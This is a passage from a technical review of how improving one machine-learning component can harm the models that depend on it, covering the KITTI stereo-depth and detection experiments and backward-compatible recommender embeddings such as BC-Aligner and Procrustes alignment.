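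The argument explains why the blender error is so hard to attribute to any one component. Without specifications, there is no agreed point at which a low-scoring word or an odd sentence counts as a fault. The argument also suggests examining where the components' outputs are combined. Kästner and colleagues point out that the reranker already acts as a learned rule for resolving conflicts, and could learn, for instance, to give lower scores to sentences that mention people. The large gain from correcting the reranker fits this view, but the reranker's position at the end of the pipeline explains the gain equally well.

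The argument is weaker as a guide to updates. It comes from an essay with no experiments of its own, and it doesn't predict which improvements will do harm. The analogy is also loose, since the plugins competed over the same characters, while the captioning models didn't compete over anything. One model had been fitted to another's outputs, and those outputs then changed. Resolution rules work best when one answer is clearly safer, as with speed, but captions have no such default.

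The essay's advice to test how components work together is more useful, but the right test can depend on how good the components are. A rule that captions may mention only listed objects would have caught the invented person. With the original detector, the same rule would have rejected good captions whenever the detector missed an object. A learned rule has a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues tuned the reranker's weights on candidate sentences written by their own language model, so updating either of the earlier models could leave the reranker out of date.

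## Car and pedestrian detection that worsened when depth estimates improved

The captioning experiment left its downstream models frozen, so retraining them might have undone some of the harm. Wu and colleagues studied harm that persists after retraining. They worked out how it can arise and deliberately produced it in small classifiers. They then found it in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use, where better distance estimates led to worse detection of cars and pedestrians.

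### A definition that allows for retraining

Let $v$ be an upstream model and $v'$ its replacement. Let $w$ be a downstream model and $w'$ the version of it that the same learning method produces from the output of $v'$. Write $\ell_v$ and $\ell_w$ for the losses (the error measures) of the two models on fixed test sets. The update is a self-defeating improvement if, for at least one downstream model,

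$$\ell_v(v') \le \ell_v(v) \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w)$$

The definition sets no minimum size for the harm and requires only one downstream model to get worse. Suppose an update has no real effect on ten downstream models, and each is equally likely, independently of the others, to score slightly better or slightly worse after retraining. The probability that at least one scores worse is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%. Taken literally, the definition would cover almost every improvement to a widely used model. A convincing example therefore needs a drop in performance larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

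The definition also keeps the downstream learning method the same. After the update, a team may recover the lost performance by using a more flexible downstream model or different training data.

### Three sources of downstream error

Wu and colleagues compare the downstream model with $w^*$, the best possible predictor for the task, and split the difference in expected loss into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell_w(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v) - \ell_w(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell_w(w \circ v) - \ell_w(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

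Here $w \circ v$ means $w$ applied to the output of $v$. $w^\dagger$ is the best possible way to use that output, $w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the best way the downstream model can represent, and $w$ is the way it learned in training. The middle terms cancel when we add the parts, so if the downstream loss rises, at least one part must have risen.

Upstream error comes from information that the upstream model fails to pass on. Suppose one model estimates an oven's temperature and a second uses that estimate to predict whether a loaf will bake well, which happens between 200 and 240 degrees. The old temperature model always reads 5 degrees too high, and the second model learns to correct for this. The new temperature model is exact except between 190 and 210 degrees, where it always outputs 200. Its average error is smaller, but ovens at 195 and 205 degrees now produce the same reading, so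 the second model cannot distinguish them even after retraining.

This can happen because the upstream test penalizes the wrong kinds of error, which the paper calls loss mismatch, or because it concentrates on inputs that matter little downstream, which is distribution mismatch. Wu and colleagues demonstrated distribution mismatch with photographs of house numbers. Their upstream network learned to separate the digits 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9 from the other five, while the downstream model had to tell 1s from 7s. Since 1 and 7 were in the same group, distinguishing them did not reduce the upstream network's error. As the researchers increased its training data from 10% to 100% of the available images, its error fell and the downstream error rose. The downstream results varied a lot between runs, perhaps because the upstream training allowed the network to merge the two digits but didn't require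 it.

Approximation error arises when the information is there but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Suppose the old temperature model wrongly outputs 150 for any oven above 240 degrees. A downstream model that can learn only a single cutoff will do perfectly by accepting readings above 200, because the fault groups the burnt loaves with the underbaked ones. With a new, exact temperature model, the good loaves lie between two cutoffs, 200 and 240, so a model with one cutoff must get some loaves wrong. In a second experiment on house numbers, Wu and colleagues added layers on top of the upstream network during training, which made its features group more tightly by digit. The upstream error fell, but a linear classifier trained on the features did worse. They expected a more flexible classifier to solve the problem.

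Estimation error comes from having too little data to find the right rule. If we allow the oven's downstream model two cutoffs, it can represent the right rule for the exact temperatures, but it must learn where to put the upper one, which it didn't need when the temperatures were faulty. With one good loaf at 230 degrees and one burnt loaf at 280, it might choose 255 and wrongly accept every loaf baked between 240 and 255. Wu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a classifier trained on only six examples, where a more accurate upstream model makes the best downstream rule more complex and harder to find.

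The split suggests how to investigate a real failure. If more downstream training data removes the harm, the cause was estimation error. If a more flexible downstream model removes it, the cause was approximation error. If neither helps, the upstream model has probably lost something needed for the task. These checks are approximate, because nobody knows $w^\dagger$ for a real system and a larger model may also need more data.

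### Two upstream models that compensate for each other

A downstream model often combines the outputs of several models, so the value of each model depends on the others. Suppose a system has to label three types of input. Models $u$ and $v$ each output positive or negative, and the downstream model outputs positive if either does.

| Input type | Share of inputs | Correct answer | Old $u$ | $v$ | New $u$ |
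|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| B | 10% | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| C | 60% | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| **Accuracy** | | | **70%** | **90%** | **90%** |

The old $u$ is a poor model by itself, but it catches exactly the inputs that $v$ misses, so the system is right 100% of the time. The team then replaces $u$ with a model that behaves like $v$. The accuracy of $u$ rises from 70% to 90%, but the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Retraining the downstream model can't recover the difference, because types B and C now both reach it as two negatives. It has to give them the same answer, so the best it can do is get the rarer type B wrong.

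To describe this case, Wu and colleagues divide the upstream error again:

$$\underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger \circ (u, v)) - \ell_w(w^\dagger \circ (u, v^\dagger_u))}_{\text{compatibility error}} + \underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger \circ (u, v^\dagger_u)) - \ell_w(w^*)}_{\text{excess upstream error}}$$

In each term, $w^\dagger$ is the best downstream model for the given pair, and $v^\dagger_u$ is the best partner for $u$. Before the update, $v$ was an ideal partner, so the compatibility error was zero. After the update, an ideal partner would flag only type B, so keeping $v$ produces a compatibility error of 10 percentage points. The excess upstream error is zero before and after the update. A team that chose $u$'s partner by the partner's accuracy alone would probably not pick the ideal one, because a model that flags only type B is right just 70% of the time.

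Errors can also cancel more directly. In another of the house-number experiments, one upstream model detected 7s and another detected 1s, in a set containing only 1s, 6s and 7s. The downstream model separated the 6s from the rest by outputting "1 or 7" whenever either upstream model detected its digit. The researchers then swapped the training labels of the most difficult 1s and 7s, which trained both upstream models to confuse them.

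On a difficult 1, the first model might wrongly report a 7 and the second might fail to report a 1. The downstream model would still give the right answer because one of them reported something. If the researchers clean up only the first model's training labels, it correctly stops reporting a 7, but the second model still misses the 1. Neither then reports anything, so the image looks like a 6 to the downstream model. Downstream error was low when both upstream models were good and fairly low when both were poor, but it rose when only one improved. Improving the second model too would fix the system, but a team that tests each update separately might reject the first improvement.

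### The stereo-vision experiment

The main experiment used KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes recorded from a car. Wu and colleagues built a system that uses images from two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, called disparity, is larger for closer objects. A network named PSMNet uses the image pair to estimate the distance to every pixel, and a fixed formula converts these distances into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Engineers call this cloud pseudo-LiDAR because it imitates the output of LiDAR, a far more expensive laser scanner. Separate models then search the points and the images for cars and for pedestrians and draw a box around each one.

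Disparity is inversely proportional to depth, so a network can learn to minimize the average error in either. The choice determines which errors count most. Suppose the disparity in pixels is 400 divided by the depth in meters. Placing an object at 11 meters when it is at 10 changes its disparity by 3.6 pixels, while placing it at 41 meters when it is at 40 changes its disparity by 0.24 pixels. Both depth errors are one meter, but the nearby one counts about 15 times as much when the error is measured in disparity.

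Wu and colleagues trained one version of PSMNet to minimize depth error and another to minimize disparity error. The disparity-trained version had the lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28. They then trained two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detected car counted as correct if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of their combined volume. For pedestrians, the threshold was 50%, and the scores cover only people within 20 meters. The last column shows the detectors' scores with true depths instead of estimates.

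| Detector | Depth-trained PSMNet | Disparity-trained PSMNet | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

A team that judged depth models by disparity and switched from the first version to the second would lose about one point on cars with either detector. On pedestrians, Point-RCNN would lose nearly seven points, a fifth of its score. Frustum PointNet's pedestrian score barely changed for boxes compared in three dimensions, but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 for boxes compared from above.

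### Why the detectors got worse

Car detection worsened because most cars in the scenes are relatively far away, and the disparity-trained model was more accurate up to 20 meters but less accurate beyond that.

| True distance | Average depth error, depth-trained | Average depth error, disparity-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 0.270 | 0.237 |
| 10–20 m | 0.491 | 0.476 |
| 20–30 m | 1.289 | 1.327 |
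| 30–40 m | 2.240 | 2.346 |
| Over 40 m | 4.205 | 4.566 |
| All distances | 0.807 | 0.820 |

This is loss mismatch, since the disparity measure gave more weight to accuracy on nearby points, while car detection depended on accuracy farther away. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from depth errors at each distance, not car detection scores at each distance.

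The pedestrian result is more puzzling because the test counted only people within 20 meters, where the disparity-trained model was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the detector's training data, which included pedestrians at every distance. The new depth model produced noisier points for distant pedestrians. They argue that this made it harder for the detector to learn the shape of a person, which would reduce its accuracy on nearby pedestrians too.

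Another set of runs supports this. When the researchers removed all points beyond 20 meters, so that the detectors learned only from nearby pedestrians, the same change of depth model improved detection.

| Pedestrian detector | Training distance | Depth-trained PSMNet | Disparity-trained PSMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | All | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Point-RCNN | Up to 20 m | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | All | 43.02 | 43.10 |
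| Frustum PointNet | Up to 20 m | 44.10 | 46.15 |

The check has a confound. Among the pedestrian runs, the researchers removed points more than a meter above the camera only in those limited to 20 meters. Still, the reversal for Point-RCNN is large and in the direction they predicted.

The reversal also shows that the new depth model preserved the information needed to detect nearby pedestrians. Wu and colleagues discuss the case as a mismatch between the upstream and downstream tasks, which counts as upstream error in their scheme. But the best possible detector for nearby pedestrians would presumably have benefited from the more accurate nearby depths. The harm seems to have come from what the detector learned from its training examples, which is closer to estimation error.

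The distinction matters for a repair because the depth update would substantially lower Point-RCNN's score only if a team kept its old training recipe. Point-RCNN scored 34.42 with the old depth model. Switching depth models and retraining as before would lower the score to 27.64. If the team also limited the training data to nearby pedestrians, the score would be 34.20, recovering almost the whole loss. The same two changes would raise Frustum PointNet's score from 43.02 to 46.15.

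### An improvement by one measure and a decline by another

The ranking of the two depth models reverses in the last row of the distance table, where the depth-trained model has the lower average depth error, at 0.807 against 0.820. Wu and colleagues also tested the switch in this direction. Replacing the disparity-trained model with the depth-trained one raised Point-RCNN's score on cars from 38.75 to 39.91, but lowered the score of the pedestrian detector trained on nearby people from 34.20 to 30.53.

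Each depth model is therefore better than the other by a reasonable measure, and switching in either direction makes some detector worse. The experiment found a trade-off between near and far accuracy, which a single average had concealed, rather than harm from a plainly better depth model. But real updates often involve such trade-offs, and a depth team that reports only one number would not see this one.

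Depth researchers do not agree on a single metric. *How to Evaluate Monocular Depth Estimation?* (2025), which concerns estimates from a single camera, describes an unusually large selection of metrics. They differ in whether they compare depths, logarithms of depths or inverse depths, and in how much they discount distant points. A model can do well on one and poorly on another, and the trade-offs are not well understood.

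An average can also hide errors concentrated in a few important pixels. *On the Over Smoothing Problem of CNN Based Disparity Estimation* (Chen, 2019) showed that disparity maps from networks such as PSMNet can look good and still produce distorted point clouds. At the edge between an object and its background, the network tends to blend the two distances, which leaves a trail of points that belong to neither. Edge pixels are a small part of an image, but a detector that learns object shapes may depend on them.

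### How strong the evidence is

The experiment's main weakness is that the KITTI scores come without repeated runs or error bars, so a one-point change in car detection could be chance. The scores fell for both detectors, but this adds only limited support because both used output from the same two trained depth networks. If one of those networks was, by chance, slightly less accurate at long distances, both detectors would perform worse. The seven-point fall in pedestrian detection is harder to attribute to chance, but it occurred with only one of the two detectors.

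All the results also come from a single dataset, KITTI. In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2021), Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues found that results on KITTI's commonly used validation images had distorted comparisons between pseudo-LiDAR and methods that use only the color image. They studied single-camera systems, and the distortion affected comparisons between different kinds of method. Wu and colleagues compared two depth models within the same kind of system, so a bias that raised both scores equally would not change their conclusion. Such a bias does make the absolute scores a less reliable guide to performance on the road.

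Better depth estimates do not usually harm detection. Park, Ambrus and colleagues (2021), in *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?*, note that two-stage detectors like these improve as the depth network becomes more accurate. The true-depth scores are consistent with this, since perfect depths would have raised every score by about 15 to 30 points. The risk is greatest with small updates, where a modest gain in one range of distances comes with a loss in another. A depth model that became much more accurate at all distances would very likely help both detectors.

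Image classification provides better support for the general claim. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognize the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and varied the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Many alternatives produced networks that were more accurate on ImageNet than the standard choice did, by statistically significant margins. But the features from these networks worked substantially worse when they were kept fixed and used for other tasks. This has the form of a self-defeating improvement, because the upstream network gets better at its own task while models trained on its output get worse. It also resembles the experiment in which a network merged 1s and 7s that its training did not require it to distinguish.

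### Whether training the models together would help

One could object that these failures result from training the models separately. If training used errors in the final detections to adjust the depth network as well as the detectors, the depth network would learn to be accurate where accuracy matters for detection. Such joint training is a good remedy for loss mismatch in a system with one purpose. Park and colleagues go further and replace the two stages with a single detector. They report that two-stage systems are more complex and tend to overfit more, fitting their training data too closely to do well on new data.

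Many systems can't be trained this way. Besides outside ownership and different update schedules, Wu and colleagues point to models written in incompatible software and training data stored in different data centers. Some models, such as the decision trees that engineers use to select features, do not provide the gradients that joint training needs. A system may also keep gaining downstream models, for example one for each new user, and joint training can't adapt an upstream model to downstream models that don't exist yet.

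Joint training can also leave a conflict between tasks unresolved. Suppose a team trains one depth network to minimize

$$\lambda L_{\text{cars}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{pedestrians}}$$

where the two losses measure errors in the final detections and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. A high value favors accuracy at the distances where most cars are, and a low value favors nearby accuracy. Moving from one value to another could improve the combined score and still make one detector worse. Someone has to choose the balance, and with hundreds of downstream models there would be hundreds of weights to set.

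The KITTI results show that this conflict can occur, but it may be avoidable. Wu and colleagues compared only two depth networks, and a third might have worked better for both detectors. A team could also give each detector its own depth network, though this would require more computation and maintenance. True depth helped both detectors, so the conflict arises only while the depth network's accuracy is limited.

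Wu and colleagues also suggest a less drastic approach, restricting the form of a model's output, but they leave it to future work and don't test it. An upstream team could calibrate its model's confidence scores, so that predictions scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time, or rescale its features to a standard spread and remove the correlations between them. This would help most when the downstream model is frozen, though it might also make learning easier for a retrained model with little data. It could not fix the three-type example, because types B and C would still produce identical outputs.

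## Recommender embeddings shared by many teams

The detectors in the KITTI experiment could get worse even after retraining. When an update changes the embeddings in a recommender system, retraining would usually repair the models that use them, but there may be too many models to retrain.

Hu, Bansal and colleagues at Stanford and Amazon studied this problem in *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022). In their setting, one team trains a model that turns every user and product into an embedding, and judges it by how well it does the team's own task, such as predicting what each person will buy next. Other teams train their own models on the same embeddings for tasks the first team didn't anticipate, such as predicting which customers will stay active. Some of these models may be undeclared consumers, unknown to the embedding team. Whenever that team releases a new version, all of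 these models start receiving embeddings that are incompatible with the ones they were trained on.

### Why old consumers can't read new embeddings

Many recommender models score a user and an item by the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and a film's is (0.8, 0.3). The score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If we rotate every embedding by 90 degrees, the user becomes (−0.1, 0.9) and the film becomes (−0.3, 0.8), but the score is still 0.75, so the recommender works as before. However, another team's model may use the first number as a measure of how much the user likes action films, and for this user that number has gone from 0.9 to −0.1.

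As Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, explain, most methods for training embeddings look only at distances or dot products. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), then

$$(Qu)^\top (Qv) = u^\top v$$

for any two embeddings $u$ and $v$, so nothing in the training favors one orientation over another. Two runs on nearly the same data can end up with the same similarities in different orientations. At Netflix, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, compared embeddings of the same users from two versions of a model two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.013.

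### Retraining everyone or keeping everything

The embedding team could ask every consumer to retrain at each release, which Maystre and colleagues call "a stringent and often impractical requirement". Consumers train on old embeddings, so they also need new versions of those. Zielnicki and Hsiao give the example of an application that samples 10 million users a day and trains on the past three months. If the embedding model is retrained from scratch every day, the application needs about 900 million recomputed embeddings every day.

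The other simple solution is to keep every version running, so that each consumer still receives the embeddings it was built for. But every old model must also process new users and products, so the computing and storage required grow with each release. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (Dzhoha and Malykh, 2026), a study from the online fashion retailer Zalando, estimates that a single set of embeddings for tens of millions of users can reach terabytes.

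Some companies keep several versions of an embedding for a while. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a central store that saves each new version under a new key. A team that uses the embedding adopts the new version by changing a setting, and can switch back immediately if its results get worse. This lets the teams that produce and use the embedding work to different schedules, but the team using it still has to adapt before the company can delete the old version.

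### A map from each version to the last

Hu and colleagues' solution is to run only the newest model and convert its output into whichever older version a consumer expects. Write $z_k$ for the embedding that version $k$ gives to some user or product, starting from version 0. Along with version $k$, the team trains a matrix $B_k$ that turns the new embedding into an approximation of the previous one:

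$$B_k z_k \approx z_{k-1}$$

The team could train the new model first and fit the matrix afterward, but the two versions may by then be too different for any matrix to connect them. So the method trains both together, minimizing

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on the embedding team's own task and $L_{\text{align}}$ measures the gap between $B_k z_k$ and $z_{k-1}$. The second term pushes the new model toward embeddings from which a matrix can recover the old ones. A larger $\lambda$ protects the consumers better and leaves the new model less freedom to improve.

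To serve a consumer built on version 0, the team applies the matrices one after another. From version 3, the conversion is

$$\tilde z_0 = B_1 B_2 B_3 z_3$$

The team can multiply the three matrices in advance and store the product, so converting an embedding takes a single matrix multiplication. The team no longer has to run the old models for its consumers. It also doesn't need to know what consumers do with the embeddings, which helps when some consumers are undeclared.

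### How small errors grow along the chain

Each matrix makes a small error, and the later matrices in the conversion can enlarge it. Let $e_k = B_k z_k - z_{k-1}$ be the error of a single step. Going back from version 2 to version 0 gives

$$B_1 B_2 z_2 = B_1 (z_1 + e_2) = z_0 + e_1 + B_1 e_2$$

The error from the second update has passed through $B_1$. Repeating the substitution for $k$ updates gives a total error of

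$$e_1 + B_1 e_2 + B_1 B_2 e_3 + \cdots + B_1 B_2 \cdots B_{k-1} e_k$$

A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value. Suppose this value is 2 for every matrix, and each single-step error has length 0.1. After four updates, the total error can reach 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 1.5, or 15 times the error of one step. An embedding team that checked only the latest step would measure an error of 0.1 each time.

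The remedy is to include the whole chain in the training. Up to a constant factor, the alignment loss for version $k$ becomes

$$\|B_k z_k - z_{k-1}\|^2 + \|B_{k-1} B_k z_k - z_{k-2}\|^2 + \cdots + \|B_1 \cdots B_k z_k - z_0\|^2$$

averaged over the training examples. The older matrices stay fixed. If $B_1$ stretches errors in one direction, an error in that direction now adds a lot to the loss, so training moves the remaining error to directions where it does less harm. Hu and colleagues call the full method BC-Aligner, where BC stands for backward compatible.

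### The test on Amazon reviews

The researchers tested the method on public Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014 in three product categories. They trained version 0 on the earliest half of the reviews and four later versions on 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. They also made the models deeper and wider with later versions, to imitate a team that improves its design. All were graph neural networks, which compute a user's or product's embedding partly from those of its neighbors in the network of reviews. The embedding team's task was to predict which products each user would review next, measured by recall@50, the share of those products that appeared among the model's top 50 suggestions.

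Five small neural networks stood in for the other teams' models. They predicted whether a user would be active, whether a user would leave a positive review, whether a product's average rating would be high, whether its ratings would vary a lot, and whether a given user would like a given product. Each was trained on version 0 and then frozen. The table gives the percentage of performance lost, compared with keeping every version, on these tasks and on the embedding team's own task.

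| Method | Instruments: consumers / own | Video games: consumers / own | Grocery: consumers / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| New embeddings with no conversion | 26.45 / 0 | 30.81 / 0 | 22.07 / 0 |
| Matrix fitted after training | 10.25 / 0 | 8.25 / 0 | 6.36 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning the previous version | 7.46 / 7.69 | 6.72 / 10.61 | 5.52 / 24.74 |
| New model trained to match the old one, no matrix | 0.80 / 9.00 | 0.62 / 9.12 | 0.33 / 11.31 |
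| Matrix trained jointly, latest step only | 1.07 / 3.67 | 1.03 / 3.98 | 2.17 / 2.90 |
| BC-Aligner | 0.65 / 2.96 | 0.59 / 3.35 | 0.07 / 3.21 |
| Never updating | 0 / 26.81 | 0 / 25.55 | 0 / 27.79 |

The percentages in the first row understate the damage. Hu and colleagues divide each drop by the score obtained when every version is kept. For the consumers, that score is an AUC, multiplied here by 100, and random guessing gets 50. With every version kept, the consumers averaged 68.66 on musical instruments, so a fall to random guessing would be a loss of only 27%. The actual loss of 26.45% left them at 50.5. On video games they fell from 72.76 to 50.3, and on groceries from 65.82 to 51.3. The frozen consumers had become almost useless, even though the new embeddings were much better at their own task.

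BC-Aligner's losses are still small when converted in the same way to a share of the consumers' advantage over guessing. On musical instruments, the consumers scored about 68.2 and so kept 97.6% of that advantage, and they kept more in the other two categories.

The roughly 3% loss on the embedding team's task is harder to judge. On musical instruments, recall@50 fell from 12.13% to about 11.8%. It would have been 8.9% without any updates, so compatibility lost about a ninth of the gain from updating. The proportions are similar for the other two categories. Zielnicki and Hsiao object to such methods because they distort the main model for the sake of other uses. A company that earns most of its revenue from the main model might well agree, and might prefer to pay for some retraining.

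Training on the whole chain cut the consumers' loss from 2.17% to 0.07% for groceries, with a smaller advantage in the other two categories. This advantage depended on training the model and matrix together. When the researchers fitted the matrix afterward, the multi-step loss made the consumers worse in all three categories, with losses of 14% to 16%.

These are averages over five tasks and several versions, without error bars, so I would not read much into the differences of a few tenths of a percent.

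The test also compares the consumers' performance with their performance on version 0. A frozen consumer does about as well as it did before the updates, but it doesn't benefit from the better embeddings. The study doesn't include retrained consumers, so it can't show how much improvement the frozen ones miss.

### Rotating finished embeddings into a fixed space

If two versions differ only in orientation, the team can rotate the new embeddings back after training, without changing how the model is trained. Finding the best rotation is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Put the old embeddings of a set of items in the columns of a matrix $Y$ and the new ones in the columns of $X$. A singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch, and another rotation or reflection, gives $YX^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$. Dropping the stretch $\Sigma$ leaves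 the best orthogonal matrix, $Q = UV^\top$. Because $Q$ preserves every dot product, the embedding team's own recommendations don't change. $Q$ also can't amplify errors, since its largest singular value is 1.

Maystre and colleagues proved a limit on how badly this can go. If the dot products in the two versions differ by a root-mean-square amount of at most $\delta$, and the embeddings have $D$ numbers, then after the rotation

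$$\text{average of } \|Qx_i - y_i\|^2 \le \sqrt{2D}\,\delta$$

For 128-dimensional embeddings of length 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 0.16, which guarantees an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92. The guarantee weakens as the new version changes which items have similar embeddings, and such changes are often the reason for an update.

Zielnicki and Hsiao add a step before the rotation. In a model that multiplies user and item embeddings, training could double the first number in every user embedding and halve it in every item embedding without changing any score, and a rotation can't undo that. They therefore apply a singular value decomposition to the table of scores, which puts the dimensions in a standard order and divides the scale evenly between users and items. They get the same result without building the full table by using a small matrix with one row and one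 column per embedding dimension. Finally, they rotate the result to match a reference version.

After this treatment, the average similarity between a user's embeddings two weeks apart rose from 0.013 to 0.82, and it was 0.75 after four weeks. Rankings made by combining new user embeddings with old item embeddings also agreed more closely with the old rankings, and the two-week measure of agreement rose from 0.035 to 0.62. Some of the remaining difference must come from real changes in what people watch. The validation shows that the embeddings are stable, but it didn't test whether a downstream model would keep its accuracy without retraining.

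Maystre and colleagues used 25 million film ratings to test consumer models that stay frozen when the embeddings they use are updated. They retrained an embedding model each month on the previous six months of ratings and tried several ways of making the versions compatible. Rotation worked best for finding similar films across versions. For predicting a film's genre with frozen classifiers, rotation beat an unrestricted matrix fitted after training, but BC-Aligner and two other methods that alter the training did better than both. With these three methods, the frozen classifiers even beat classifiers retrained on the new, unaligned embeddings, so training for compatibility may sometimes improve the embeddings themselves.

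Fitting a map afterward worked better here than in the Amazon test, where losses were 6% to 10%. The updates were probably easier to undo because the film model kept its design and most of its data from month to month, while the Amazon models grew and their training data nearly doubled.

Alignment can also help consumers that do retrain. *Cross-Day Compatibility of Daily Item Embeddings* (Wang, 2026) studied a click model at the internet company LY Corporation. The model trained on six days of data, each with its own version of the item embeddings. It had to learn from all six versions at once, much like the click model that learned a compromise weight when half its data carried an old signal. Aligning the versions by rotation raised GAUC, a measure of how well the model ranks the ads within each request, by 2.6%. Starting each day's training from the previous day's embeddings raised it by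 3.5%.

That second method also made the embeddings grow longer each day, and by the eighth day their average length was about twice that of independently trained ones. Rescaling them daily nearly stopped the growth and gave the highest GAUC, 4.0% above the baseline, though the difference from the version without rescaling was within the margin of error.

Wang also found that judging compatibility by similarity alone can be misleading. An unrestricted linear map with an added offset brought the versions closer together than a rotation did, but it reduced the embeddings' ability to find related items by 58%. This barely affected the click model, which had a GAUC gain of 2.8%, but it would presumably hurt a consumer that uses the embeddings to look up related items.

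### Retraining in order at Spotify, converting at LinkedIn

Spotify chose to retrain every model in its chain. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain, which starts with models that produce track embeddings. A second model combines these with other information to produce an embedding of 120 numbers for each of more than 600 million users. Models for particular tasks, such as predicting whether someone will follow an artist, use the user embeddings and sometimes the track embeddings.

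Each retraining creates a numbered batch of embeddings. When a track model finishes retraining, its new batch becomes "current" and the previous one becomes "legacy". The user model keeps using the legacy batch while it retrains on the current one, then switches to the current one. Its retraining creates a new batch of user embeddings, which starts the same process for the task models. Every model must use the same batches in training and in service, and compare embeddings only within a batch. This rule matters most for a task model that takes both track and user embeddings, because it could otherwise combine new track embeddings with user embeddings built from old ones.

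Spotify limits the overhead by keeping only two batches per model and retraining the chain once every few months. The user embeddings stay fresh in the meantime because the fixed model processes new listening data at least daily. Fazelnia and colleagues report no measurements of the scheme itself, such as how long a full round takes. With only two batches, a task model that is slow to retrain could lose its legacy input if the upstream model were retrained again first, so the slowest consumer limits how often the others can update. The scheme also requires that the company can make every consumer retrain automatically.

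Without such automation, migrating to new embeddings can be slow. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that limited capacity usually forces LinkedIn to retire old embeddings when it deploys new ones. Downstream models have to retrain first, so a migration often takes months or even quarters. Following Hu and colleagues, the LinkedIn team now learns a matrix that converts each new version into the previous one. In live tests, downstream models did as well with the converted embeddings as before, and the team has to maintain only the matrix instead of the old model.

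This is useful evidence that the idea works outside a benchmark, but Liu and colleagues give no figures for the comparison. They also describe converting embeddings back by only one version. A consumer that skipped several updates would depend on a chain of matrices, and errors can grow along it. The team says that retraining is "not (always) required", but a consumer would still have to retrain to get the full benefit of a new version.

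### Rolling back a ranker but not its inputs

Engineers usually restore the old model when a new one causes trouble, but Dzhoha and Malykh point out that this can fail when the model uses embeddings from a store that holds only the latest version. Suppose Zalando deploys a new ranking model along with updated user embeddings, and sales drop. Engineers can restore last week's ranker within minutes, but the store has overwritten last week's embeddings, so the old ranker receives inputs it was not trained on. Restoring terabytes of old embeddings in real time is often impossible, which leaves engineers to either keep the faulty new model or run the old one on the wrong embeddings. A milder mismatch occurs in ordinary releases, when a ranker trained on Monday's embeddings goes live on Wednesday.

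The solution is to give the embeddings a meaning that never changes. A fixed model called CLIP turns each product's pictures and description into an embedding. A user's long-term embedding is the plain average of the embeddings of products that person interacted with between 60 days and a year ago. As time passes, products enter and leave this window. If every product embedding has length 1, the average can move by at most $\tau$, the number of products entering and leaving divided by the total number in the window.

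Over ten days the average turnover was 5.4%, and a user's old and new embeddings had a mean cosine similarity of 0.985. Dzhoha and Malykh then simulated rollbacks by pairing an older ranker with newer embeddings. That ranker's ranking quality declined less than that of an older ranker without long-term embeddings, by 0.69% for a one-day rollback and 1.65% for ten days. This supports the claim that these embeddings are safe to roll back against, but the test didn't include ordinary learned embeddings, so it doesn't show how much damage a rollback does with them.

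In a live test, adding the long-term embeddings raised engagement by 0.61% and revenue by 0.42%. But keeping them stable limited what they could express. For example, pictures and descriptions contain little information about how much a customer cares about price. A version that learned from behavior but was constrained to the same fixed space improved ranking quality by a further 2.1% in offline tests.

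Dzhoha and Malykh prefer this to rotating embeddings after training, partly because rotation relies on items that appear in both versions, and in some systems items disappear quickly. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, found that half the ads in Meta's system were gone after six days. Meta's models had assigned ads to rows of a shared embedding table at random, so a row trained on one ad could soon represent an unrelated one.

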